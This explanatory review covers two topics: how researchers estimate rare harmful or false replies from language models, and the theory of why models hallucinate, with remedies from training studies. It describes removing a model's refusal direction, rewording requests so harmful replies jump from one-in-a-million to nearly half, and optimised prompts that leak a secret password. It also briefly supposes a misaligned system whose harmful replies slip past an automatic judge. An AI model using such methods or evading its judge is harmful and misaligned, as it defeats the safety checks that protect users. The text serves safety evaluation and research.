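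In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimated how often a model gives harmful replies by extrapolating from less safe versions of it. They mixed the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy whose refusal direction had been removed, in varying proportions. As the original model's share grew, the logarithm of the rate of harmful replies fell in roughly a straight line. They measured the rate in mixtures where it was high enough to observe, then extended the line to the original model. They tested whether this method could identify, among requests that got no harmful reply in 100 attempts, those that would get at least one in 100,000. It matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies and beat importance sampling. The straight line was observed in only one pair of models, and no theory guarantees that it holds elsewhere.

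A model can also fail every time on a prompt that rarely occurs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied tiny models with one to four layers, using greedy decoding so that each input always gave the same output. They estimated how often a random input would make the model produce one particular token, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and checked each estimate against about four billion ordinary samples. Importance sampling over inputs did best. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that this kind of search often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and then returns an estimate of zero. They also found that the best method depends on how harmful each kind of error is, so one that tends to overestimate can be preferable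 when a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses methods from statistical physics to find children's stories that are unusually hard to read. The procedure repeatedly rewrites a story from a random point onwards and tends to keep the more extreme versions. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million generations were enough to study stories expected only once in a hundred trillion samples. The search can approach an extreme in small steps because a readability score changes gradually. A wrong paracetamol dose would be harder to find this way, because an answer is either right or wrong.

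### The same request in other words

An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for another wording of the same request. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without asking it to make them more effective. They then used importance sampling to estimate each paraphrase's failure probability.

For one request, Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. On the same request, Llama-3.1-8B's probability rose from about one in eight million to 28%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from one in 5,000 to 45%. On another request, Phi-4's probability rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

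Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates the increase, so the researchers checked with ordinary sampling. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 replies to the original wording and 100 to the worst paraphrase. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

A failure that is rare with one wording of a request can therefore be common with another. If a user picked at random among Phi-4's 25 paraphrases of that first request, the chance of a harmful reply would be at least 0.19/25, or about 0.8%, even if the other 24 never failed. This is about 8,000 times the rate for the original wording. An evaluator who tested only the original wording before and after a change to the data might report a large improvement when the risk to users had hardly changed.

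### Forecasting the worst prompt

Users will also send prompts that no evaluator thought of. Jones and colleagues use a much smaller test set to forecast how bad the worst of these prompts will be. They compare this to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

They first convert each prompt's failure probability p into a score,

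ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods, describes how the highest values in a large sample behave. For one common family of distributions, the Gumbel family, the share S of prompts scoring above ψ eventually follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. They then set S to 1/n to get the score that one prompt in n should exceed, −(ln n + b)/a, and convert that score back into a probability.

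Suppose the worst of 1,000 test prompts has a failure probability of one in a million, and the fitted line adds 0.5 to the top score for every tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast failure probability is then about one in 4,400 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about one in 160 for the worst of 100,000. A test with no failures can therefore still lead to a forecast of failures soon after release.

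To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write prompts asking for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, up to 900 times as many. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

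For these results, the researchers mostly computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it, instead of sampling thousands of replies to each prompt to estimate the failure probability. This takes a single run of the model and gives exact values, however small. But it leaves out other wordings of the same instructions, so it can be far below the true failure probability. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 replies to each prompt and checked for the key word anywhere in the text. The forecasts remained accurate, though so few replies can't measure probabilities much below 1%.

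Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates. They used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict the chance that at least one prompt in a new set would have a failure probability above a given level, and the predictions matched the other 70% well. They calculated these chances directly from the test results, without fitting a line. This avoids assumptions about the shape of the tail, but it can never predict a failure probability higher than the highest one in the test.

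Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, analyzed mathematically when the fitted line gives wrong forecasts. With the usual settings, it tends to forecast too much risk. This is the safer error, and it fits the finding that only a minority of forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. But the forecast can be dangerously low when the test set happens to miss a rare group of prompts with a high failure rate, because the line then describes only ordinary prompts. Recalibrating the forecast or fitting a different curve does not help, because the test results contain no information about the missing group.

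They created this situation in a game in which a language model had to keep a password secret. Most prompts used ordinary tricks to extract it, and a few contained text optimised to break the model. For one password, the forecast for the worst prompt corresponded to a 35% chance of a leak, but the actual chance was 93%. In about a million real ChatGPT conversations, the shape of the tail varied widely with what they measured, such as reply length or toxicity, so no single correction would suit every case.

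To fix this, they fine-tuned the model until its failures became predictable. At first, training often achieved this by making many prompts riskier, so they blocked any update that would raise a prompt's risk. With this constraint, the squared error of the forecasts in the password game fell about sixtyfold, and leaks became much rarer. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the researchers had designed the rare group themselves.

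Missed groups of prompts are a particular concern for curated models. If curation removes the common failures but a few unusual prompts still cause failures, a test set of ordinary prompts would lead to a forecast that understates the failure rate. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and did not test what happens when users change their behaviour after release.

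### Judges, small models and single questions

All the methods for judging whole replies depend on an automatic judge, so they measure how often the judge flags a reply. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, a model that never fails will still have a measured failure rate of about one in 100,000, however many replies are sampled. The judge can also miss failures. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might produce harmful replies that the judge does not recognise.

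Most of the experiments used small open-weight models, because importance sampling and the competing methods need access to a model's internal values or token probabilities. Jones and colleagues could study Claude models because most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes them. Outside evaluators of a commercial model can usually only send it prompts and count the failures.

The experiments also used single questions and models that answer without a long chain of reasoning. Angell and colleagues give formulas for extending their method to reasoning models and conversations, but did not test them. Replies in these settings run to thousands of tokens, which would probably make the ratios between the original and altered models much more erratic.

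There is less evidence on false answers than on harmful ones. Steering a model with a refusal direction makes it comply with many kinds of harmful request, but there may be no similar direction that makes it give a paracetamol dose of fourteen grams instead of four. The questions that Angell and colleagues used for hallucination encouraged models to make things up, so the results may not apply to rare-path failures. For now, a developer who wants to know whether better data has halved the rate of a one-in-10,000 dosing error may have to draw the 470,000 answers from each model.

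## Why models trained only on true statements still produce false ones

Suppose a user asks a language model for a birthday that appears nowhere in its training data, and the model has to name a date. If the model gives all 365 dates the same probability, each wrong date is unlikely, at about 0.27%, but the model will name one of the 364 wrong dates about 99.7% of the time. Removing false statements from the training data would not help, because the error comes from a missing fact.

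This is not a rare-path failure, but researchers have built a theory on such cases that predicts how often a model trained only on true statements will produce false ones. The theory applies to some kinds of fact but not to others, such as the paracetamol dose.

### Why good prediction leads to guessing

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its average loss, where the loss on a piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that text. Suppose a new document gives a stranger's birthday. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9, whichever date follows. If it instead puts 99% on one date and spreads the rest over the others, its average loss is about 10.5, because the birthday is usually another date. Putting 99% on "I don't know" and spreading the rest over the dates also gives a loss of about 10.5, because the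 document gives a date. The even spread gives the lowest average loss, but sampling from it produces a false birthday 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate the same conflict with a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but nearly every sentence a model makes up about a particular person's meal will be false.

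Both examples depend on calibration, which means that a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the source of its training data. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it gives a certain probability have that same probability, on average, in the source. This is a modest requirement, since a forecaster who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day also meets it.

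### A lower bound from facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala proved their result for a simplified world. Each training document contains at most one statement, every statement in the data is true, and the documents are independent draws from a fixed source. The statements are arbitrary, which means that nobody could work out a missing one from the others. The model then generates statements without a prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ,

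g(H) ≥ M − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- g(H) is the hallucination rate, the probability that a statement the model generates belongs to H, the set of false statements.
- M is the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by n, the number of documents.
- Mis is the model's miscalibration, which runs from 0 for a calibrated model to 1.
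- s describes how rare true statements are. There are at least e^s false statements for every true one.
- δ is the largest chance that the bound fails to hold.

Suppose 20% of a million training documents contain a fact that appears in no other document, false statements outnumber true ones by a million to one, and the model is perfectly calibrated. With δ, the probability that the bound fails, set at 1%, the bound subtracts 0.03 percentage points for the ratio of true to false statements and 0.6 for sampling error. The model will therefore produce a false statement at least 19.3% of the time, even though its training data contained none.

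The bound includes M, the singleton rate, because M estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next document from the source would contain a fact absent from the training data. If one document is removed at random from the collection, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when that fact was a singleton. A fact with probability q is absent from n documents with probability (1 − q)^n, so the expected missing mass is the sum of q(1 − q)^n over all facts. The expected singleton rate is the sum of q(1 − q)^(n−1), which is almost the same when n is large. I. J. Good published this estimator in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

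A calibrated model has to give statements outside its training data a total probability of roughly the missing mass or more. Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so the model cannot pick out the few true ones. Nearly all of that probability therefore falls on false statements.

Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that repeats known facts most of the time and picks a random unseen statement with probability M. It hallucinates at a rate of at most M, so no one could prove a much higher minimum rate in this setting.

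The bound applies separately to each type of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should hallucinate on about half of the lunches it describes. By contrast, the title of a published article usually appears on its authors' web pages and in several indexes, so not many titles appear only once. Kalai and Vempala also point out that developers work hard to remove duplicate documents. This probably leaves some repeated facts with only one appearance, although the estimate assumes independent draws and so does not strictly apply to data without duplicates.

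### Generating is at least as hard as judging

Kalai and Vempala returned to the problem with two colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, where they derived a more general bound by comparing generation with a simpler task. Take a test in which half of the statements come from an error-free source and half are random errors. The task is to mark each statement as valid or not. Any language model can do this if it marks a statement as valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The researchers proved that

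error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − m,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and m measures miscalibration. To find m, add up the probability that the model gives to all the statements it marks as valid, do the same with the source's probabilities, and take the difference.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, accepting errors and rejecting valid statements. The two halves of the test count equally, so twice the misclassification rate equals the share of all errors that the classifier accepts plus the probability that it rejects a valid statement drawn from the source.

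Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| in the model. If the classifier accepts 5% of all errors, the model therefore generates accepted errors more than 5% of the time. The model gives the rejected statements the same total probability as the source does, to within m. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and errors account for the rest. Adding the probabilities of accepted and rejected errors gives the bound.

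The birthday example shows how tight the lower bound on the error rate can be. A model with no information about a person's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the correct one, and misclassifies half of the test. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

Ordinary pretraining should make m small. If the model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, raising their probabilities by the same factor would lower the loss, so training would move the model in that direction. Developers can estimate m by comparing how often training texts and generated texts fall above the threshold.

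"Why Language Models Hallucinate" extends the singleton bound to prompts and to training data that contains "I don't know" answers. Suppose 20% of a billion training examples are questions that appear once with a real answer, and each question has 364 possible wrong answers. The bound is that 20% minus correction terms of about one percentage point, so a calibrated model will wrongly answer at least about 19% of questions drawn from the same distribution.

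Models trained only on true statements can also make errors on facts that follow a pattern. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it, so it can't use an earlier "she" or "he" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If the two versions are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Its sister model R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and counted one. Assuming that the two had similar training data, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the difference to the models themselves. More careful curation would probably not have fixed V3's error.

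### Models that escape the bound

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats sentences from an error-free collection. The bound allows this because both models are badly calibrated. If the missing mass is 20%, the source assigns only 80% of its probability to statements the repeating model has seen, while the model assigns them 100%. The miscalibration m is then 20%, which cancels a singleton rate of 20% in the bound.

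*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a program that avoids hallucination by answering only what it can with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Hallucination is therefore unavoidable only for models that reproduce the distribution of their training text, as base models do after pretraining. Post-training can move a model away from that distribution, for example by teaching it to abstain. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which the paper reprints, show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

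### Producing anything new

A model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration, but Das and Srivastava (2026) proved in *Innovation* that, in Kalai and Vempala's framework, it is almost impossible for even an uncalibrated model to produce new statements without also producing false ones. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to a statement outside its training data. A model trained only on true statements can hallucinate only by innovating, because every statement in its data is true.

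The reverse holds with high probability. Suppose there are at most a billion true statements and 10^15 unseen ones. If all the unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being so. Any new statement that the model can produce is therefore almost certainly false. If K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen ones, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

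g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(δ|U|)),

where g(U) is the probability that the model gives to unseen statements. With the same numbers and δ at 1%, at least 99.99% of that probability goes to false ones.

Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't depend on the number of documents, which settles a question the earlier work left open. Kalai and Vempala had two versions of their bound, and the one with weaker assumptions has an error term that grows with the number of documents. In this example, that version becomes useless at about 10,000 documents, so it couldn't rule out that a large enough collection would eliminate hallucination. More data can shrink the missing mass, and a model may then produce fewer new statements. But as long as the model gives new statements some fixed amount of probability, more data alone won't make them true.

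The bounds are much weaker when derived from the missing mass instead of the model's own behaviour. They then guarantee only that the hallucination rate is at least about the missing mass divided by K + 1, which is practically zero if K is a billion.

Das and Srivastava also trained small models on 2,350 customer reviews. The models predicted each word from the one to six words before it. The share of generated texts that were new closely tracked the share that judges rejected, whether the judges were the researchers or four language models. But the judges decided whether each text could be a review, so the experiment tested whether the text made sense and gives little evidence about factual errors.

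The theorem assumes that no unseen statement is more plausible than any other. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for most of science, where known results make some untested ideas much more likely than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) showed in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this assumption leaves a model almost no chance of saying anything both new and true. They replaced it with a "frontier" of plausible unseen statements, each with a chance between α and β of being true. A model that draws statements from this frontier produces between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) true ones for every false one. If the chance is always one half, it produces one true statement for every false one.

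In their version, the singleton rate limits both how many discoveries a calibrated model can make and how often it hallucinates. In their experiments, models trained on more singletons made more discoveries. Removing rarely mentioned facts to reduce hallucination might therefore also lose true statements that the model could have worked out.

### When enough data makes the rate negligible

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They proved that, given enough good data, some training method can push the hallucination rate below any chosen level. The same method works whatever the correct answers are and whatever questions people ask.

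One impossibility result comes from the theory of computation. One can list all possible language models in order, and all possible questions in order. One can then define the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of every model up to the same position in the list. The tenth model is then wrong on the tenth question and every later one, and every other model is likewise wrong from its own position onwards. Every model therefore hallucinates on infinitely many questions, no matter how its developer trained it.

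Infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. If people ask question number i with probability 1/2^i, all the questions after the twentieth together make up less than one in a million of those asked. A model that answers the first twenty correctly can be wrong on all the rest and still almost never give a wrong answer in practice.

To prove that a low failure rate is achievable, Suzuki and colleagues used a program that stores every question and answer in its training data. The program gives the stored answer to any question it has seen and an empty reply to any other. Very long questions are rare, and with enough data the program will have seen nearly all the short ones that people ask. Its failure rate therefore falls towards zero as the training data grows, even if an empty reply counts as a failure.

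Suppose questions use only 26 letters and a space, and all but 0.5% of them have at most 20 characters, which is too short for "What is the capital of Australia?" To guarantee a failure rate below 1% with 99% confidence, the formula in Suzuki and colleagues' paper requires about 10^34 examples. They also proved that, without assumptions about the structure of language, every method needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the questions. They don't suggest that real models need so much data. They argue that real models hallucinate because of their data or training method, not because of limits set by the theory of computation.

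Suzuki and colleagues set Kalai and Vempala's bound aside on the grounds that it concerns training data that differs from the real world. That is a misreading, because Kalai and Vempala draw the training data from the same source they use to judge the model. The two results differ mainly in the amount of data. Suzuki and colleagues let the collection grow until almost no question is new, so the missing mass and the singleton bound are both close to zero. Kalai and Vempala calculate what a collection of a given size leaves out. Developers also have a fixed amount of data, and a model can learn an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, only if the data contains it.

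### Never being wrong and covering everything

The storing program avoids errors by never producing anything new, but a useful model usually has to. A separate line of research studies how much a model can produce if it must eventually stop making mistakes. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) points out that a program can easily avoid all errors by only repeating its training examples, or cover every valid output by being able to output every possible string.

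Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan modeled the question as a game in 2024. An opponent secretly chooses a "language", meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known and possibly infinite list of candidates. The opponent then shows strings from this language one at a time, and after each one the player has to produce a new valid string. The player wins if it makes no mistakes after some point. They proved that the player has a winning strategy for every such list.

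Suppose the valid strings are either all the positive whole numbers or all of them except one. However many examples the player has seen, any number that has not appeared could be the forbidden one. The player can still win by always naming an unseen number larger than the count of examples so far, because once the count passes the forbidden number, the player will never name it again. But this strategy always leaves out smaller numbers, most of them valid. To name every valid number and no invalid one, the player would have to know which number, if any, is forbidden, and the player can't learn that from the examples.

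*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that, for most interesting collections of languages, no model that generates text token by token can both stop making mistakes and cover every valid string. Later work extended the result to other kinds of models. The conflict disappears for every such collection if the model also sees invalid strings labelled as invalid. In the number game, a single message that 42 is forbidden would be enough to remove the conflict.

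If a developer removes every false statement from the training data, the model sees only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that post-training feedback, which can mark answers as wrong, may be crucial for reducing hallucination without narrowing what a model can say.

Their definition of coverage is strict, since leaving out a single valid string counts as failure. Kleinberg and Fan Wei later used a milder definition that measures the fraction of valid strings the player produces. They found a strategy that eventually stops making mistakes and still produces at least half of the valid strings, measured by long-run density. Half is the best possible result, because the opponent can use up the other half as examples.

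In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) ranked strings by how plausible or simple they are, and counted a string only if the player produced it by a deadline that depends on its rank. Whatever the deadlines, for some collections of languages a player who eventually stops making mistakes can produce only a vanishing fraction of the valid strings on time. These collections contain nested languages, each of which makes up a vanishing fraction of one largest language that contains them all. The opponent can show examples from a smaller language for a very long time, and a player who must avoid errors has to stay inside it while the deadlines for the largest language pass.

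A player whose mistakes become rarer but never stop can do much better, covering half of the valid strings on time if the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to rank. In this game, covering the language on time requires occasional errors. For example, if the string of rank i is due by step i², so that the hundredth string is due by step 10,000, the error rate can't fall much faster than 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far. Ignoring constant factors, that is one mistake in 1,000 after a million outputs and one in a million after a trillion.

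These results describe the worst case over collections that the researchers built to be difficult, so they don't predict the error rate of any real model. This is even more true of *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026), which constructs, for every error rate above zero, a collection of languages on which a player can achieve that error rate but no lower one. These collections are too large to fit on even an infinite numbered list, whereas the languages that a computer program can recognise do fit on one.

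Their paper also includes a warning that applies to ordinary tests. A player can keep its error rate low by repeating a few correct strings, even if a large share of the distinct strings it produces are wrong. Similarly, a curated model might have a lower error rate than its predecessor only because it repeats the same safe answers more often.

### What the bounds leave out

The singleton bound implies almost nothing about errors on facts that appear many times in the training data. Thousands of documents give the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, so it adds nothing to the singleton rate, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about such facts. They note that models still invent references to books and articles, which usually appear more than once in the data. They suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause, since a model has to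 store much else besides titles.

The bound is also too coarse for rare-path failures. With a billion documents and δ at 1%, its last term is about two in 10,000, which would cancel a failure rate of one in 10,000 implied by the singleton rate. Softmax keeps the probability of every wrong dose above zero, but none of these theorems determines whether that probability is one in 10,000 or one in a trillion.

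Facts that follow from rules are another exception. A model can learn to tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the pair, so errors on such comparisons are not statistically inevitable. Many facts partly follow from rules. If the training data describes the woman's lunch last Tuesday, it also implies that she has eaten at that restaurant at least once, but the framework treats the two facts as unrelated.

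The bounds also do not apply to facts that a system looks up when it answers. Kalai and Vempala point out that consulting a database can help even if a developer builds it entirely from the training data. When a model summarises a document the user supplied, software can in principle check the summary and reject any claim the document does not contain. Neither remedy requires changing the training data.

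Some of the simplifications probably make the bounds too low, because real training data contains mistakes that models can copy, and users ask questions unlike those in the data. Other simplifications could make the bounds too high. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that models might hallucinate less when a document contains several related facts, as most documents do.

The bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is less informative about harmful answers than about false ones. It holds for any set of errors, so a developer could define the errors as harmful answers and train only on harmless text. But harmful answers have more in common with one another than wrong birthdays do, and a good classifier can recognise many of them. The misclassification rate could then be low and the lower bound close to zero. A lower bound near zero is compatible with both high and low rates of harmful answers,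 so only experiments can show how a model trained on harmless text behaves.

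## Reducing false answers by repeating facts and teaching abstention

The singleton bound applies to calibrated models and depends on the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. A developer can therefore lower the rate of false statements by reducing that share or by making the model less calibrated. Repeating some training examples gives the model more practice on those facts than their natural frequency would. Examples that answer "I don't know" teach the model to abstain where it would otherwise guess.

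### Repeating a small part of the data

Miao and Kearns (2025; published in *PNAS* in February 2026) tested the bound experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with a very simple model trained on film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The model predicts each item in a record from the one before it. As the singleton rate in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This share could stay below the singleton rate without violating the bound because the models' miscalibration also rose.

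They then fine-tuned four language models, T5-Small, T5-Large, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, on invented biographies. Each of the 10,000 biographies gave a person's name, birth date, home town, college, degree subject, job and employer. The researchers drew some biographies far more often than others to make training sets with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models hallucinated less and learned faster when fewer biographies appeared only once. But all the training sets were the same size, so those with more repetition described fewer people.

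Miao and Kearns tested whether repetition helps when the singleton rate is fixed. They trained T5-Small on a dataset with 27.65% singletons, using normal training for the first two-thirds of the run. For the last third, they showed a random 5% of the examples ten times as often, so those examples then made up about a third of the training material. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%.

They measured accuracy separately, by giving the model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "'s birthday is", and checking its most likely completion. Accuracy stayed about the same after the repetition began. Without repetition, it kept improving slowly but the hallucination rate stayed high, so repetition gives the developer fewer false biographies but slightly lower accuracy.

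The result depended heavily on the type of model. T5-Large behaved like T5-Small, but late repetition made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Repetition at the start of training cut the GPT-2 models' hallucination rates by 8% to 10% and left the final rates of the T5 models unchanged. Repetition at both stages helped none of the four models. Miao and Kearns suggest that the results differ because T5 reads its whole input in both directions, while GPT-2 reads only from left to right. Most current chat models are built like GPT-2, so developers can probably expect something closer to its smaller improvement.

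### Where the improvement comes from, and its cost

Repetition moves probability from statements the model has barely learned to statements it has learned well. Suppose a model gives 60% of its probability to well-learned biographies, which are nearly always right, and 40% to uncertain ones, half of which contain an error. Its hallucination rate is about 20%. If repetition raises the well-learned share to 76%, the rate falls to about 12%, a 40% reduction. But an uncertain biography is still as likely to be wrong as before, and the model has learned nothing new about the person it describes.

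With the film records, the improvement came from repeating some facts more than others. Giving extra weight to 312 of 5,000 records halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Giving every record the same extra weight returned the rate to where it had started, because the relative frequencies were unchanged.

Repeating some facts more than others could also bias the model towards those facts. Miao and Kearns compare this risk to "Golden Gate Claude", an Anthropic demonstration in which amplifying one internal feature made a chatbot constantly bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. Their hallucination measure would not detect this bias, because a model can score well by repeating a few correct biographies.

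Repetition might also weaken a model's grasp of general rules. Developers usually remove duplicate documents because duplicates make a model more likely to memorise its examples. A model that has seen "17 + 38 = 55" ten times may be better at that sum and no better at others. Miao and Kearns did not test for this effect. They suspect that repeating singletons would work better than repeating a random selection, which includes facts the model already knows well.

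Their two measures do not directly test for rare-path failures. The hallucination rate is measured on text the model generates without a question, and the accuracy test covers only the most likely completion.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Repeating facts in the training data strengthens a model's recall of them. Developers also use fine-tuning to add new facts, which can make a model less reliable. Suppose a fine-tuning set includes a question about when a little-known sculptor was born, and the answer was not in the model's earlier training data. Training still rewards the model for producing one particular date. After thousands of such examples, the model may have learned to give a specific answer even when it has no information.

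In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on new facts began to give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. Kang and colleagues found the same year that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those responses were confident answers, the model also answers confidently.

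Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier experiment and looked for the cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They asked a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, each question 20 times, with different sample questions in the prompt each time. They counted a fact as known if the model consistently got it right and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

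During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. That accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. A copy fine-tuned only on known facts finished at 96%. Every fact in both datasets was true, so checking the data only for falsehoods would have removed nothing.

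Leaving out unfamiliar facts prevents the damage, but the model then learns nothing new. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) instead proposes adding a small number of already-known facts late in fine-tuning, which reduced hallucination without the work of filtering the whole dataset. Like the late repetition that helped the T5 models, this reinforces known facts at the end of training.

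Kaplan and colleagues changed the training method instead. They saved a copy of the model after one pass over the known facts, then continued training with a penalty for moving its token probabilities away from the saved copy's. This technique, called self-distillation, reduced the drop in accuracy on held-out facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning. When new facts were not needed, they updated only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. The model then learned the format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and kept 93% accuracy on held-out facts.

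Another experiment used 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on held-out facts 7.4 points below the best accuracy any model reached. With self-distillation, the gap was 1.7 points, and the model did slightly better on a test of instruction following.

### Forgetting or a habit of guessing

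A model might forget known facts because fine-tuning teaches it to guess, because new facts use up limited storage, or because new facts interfere with similar old ones. To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues made up places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names resembling real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If guessing or storage were the main cause, both kinds of name should cause similar forgetting.

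After a million new facts about places with city-like names, accuracy on held-out facts was 39 points below its peak. With random codes instead, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every scale, although the model had learned all the new facts in both cases. Partly scrambled names fell in between. With 10,000 new facts, the drop was 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two degrees of scrambling, and 10.3 for city-like names.

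Their explanation treats the model as a memory that finds each answer through an internal representation of the subject. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two representations are similar. Approximately,

chance of forgetting a fact = g(m / (η√(S/d))), where g falls as the value in brackets rises.

Here m is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of its closest competitor, and d is the size of the internal representation. The learning rate, η, is how far each training step moves the model. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to the old fact. Adding more new facts does little harm if they resemble nothing the model has already learned. The formula predicts which facts are more at risk but not exact rates.

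The account implies that fine-tuning can make rare-path failures more likely by shrinking the gap m between a right answer and a wrong one, even when the right answer remains the most likely. The experiment did not measure this effect. Under softmax, if m falls from 6.9 to 4.6, the probability of the wrong answer relative to the right one rises from about one in 1,000 to one in 100.

These results do not rule out learned guessing, because the model could already answer every held-out question, and a habit of guessing would show mainly on questions it could not answer. Interference probably explains most of the lost knowledge, while the finding by Kang and colleagues concerns how a model responds to questions it never knew the answer to.

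### Examples that say "I don't know"

If a model copies how its fine-tuning data handles unfamiliar questions, a developer can teach it to abstain by changing that data. The developer could adapt the sorting method used by Kaplan and colleagues by asking the model each question many times, keeping the dataset's answers to those it gets right, and replacing the answers to those it never gets right with "I don't know". This often removes true statements from the data. The curated dataset fits only the model the developer tested, because a larger model may know many of the answers that a smaller one lacks.

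Abstention examples reverse the incentive that leads to guessing in pretraining, because they make "I don't know" the prediction with the lowest loss.

The effect of abstention training still depends on what the examples contain. Suppose 95% of the unfamiliar questions in a fine-tuning set have "I don't know" as the answer, and the other 5% have a specific answer because the sorting missed them. Asked for a stranger's birthday, a model that reproduced these proportions would abstain in 95 of 100 draws and name a date in the other five, almost always the wrong one. Without the abstention examples, it would have been wrong nearly every time, so the training would make the failure much rarer but also harder to find.

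### Tests that reward guessing

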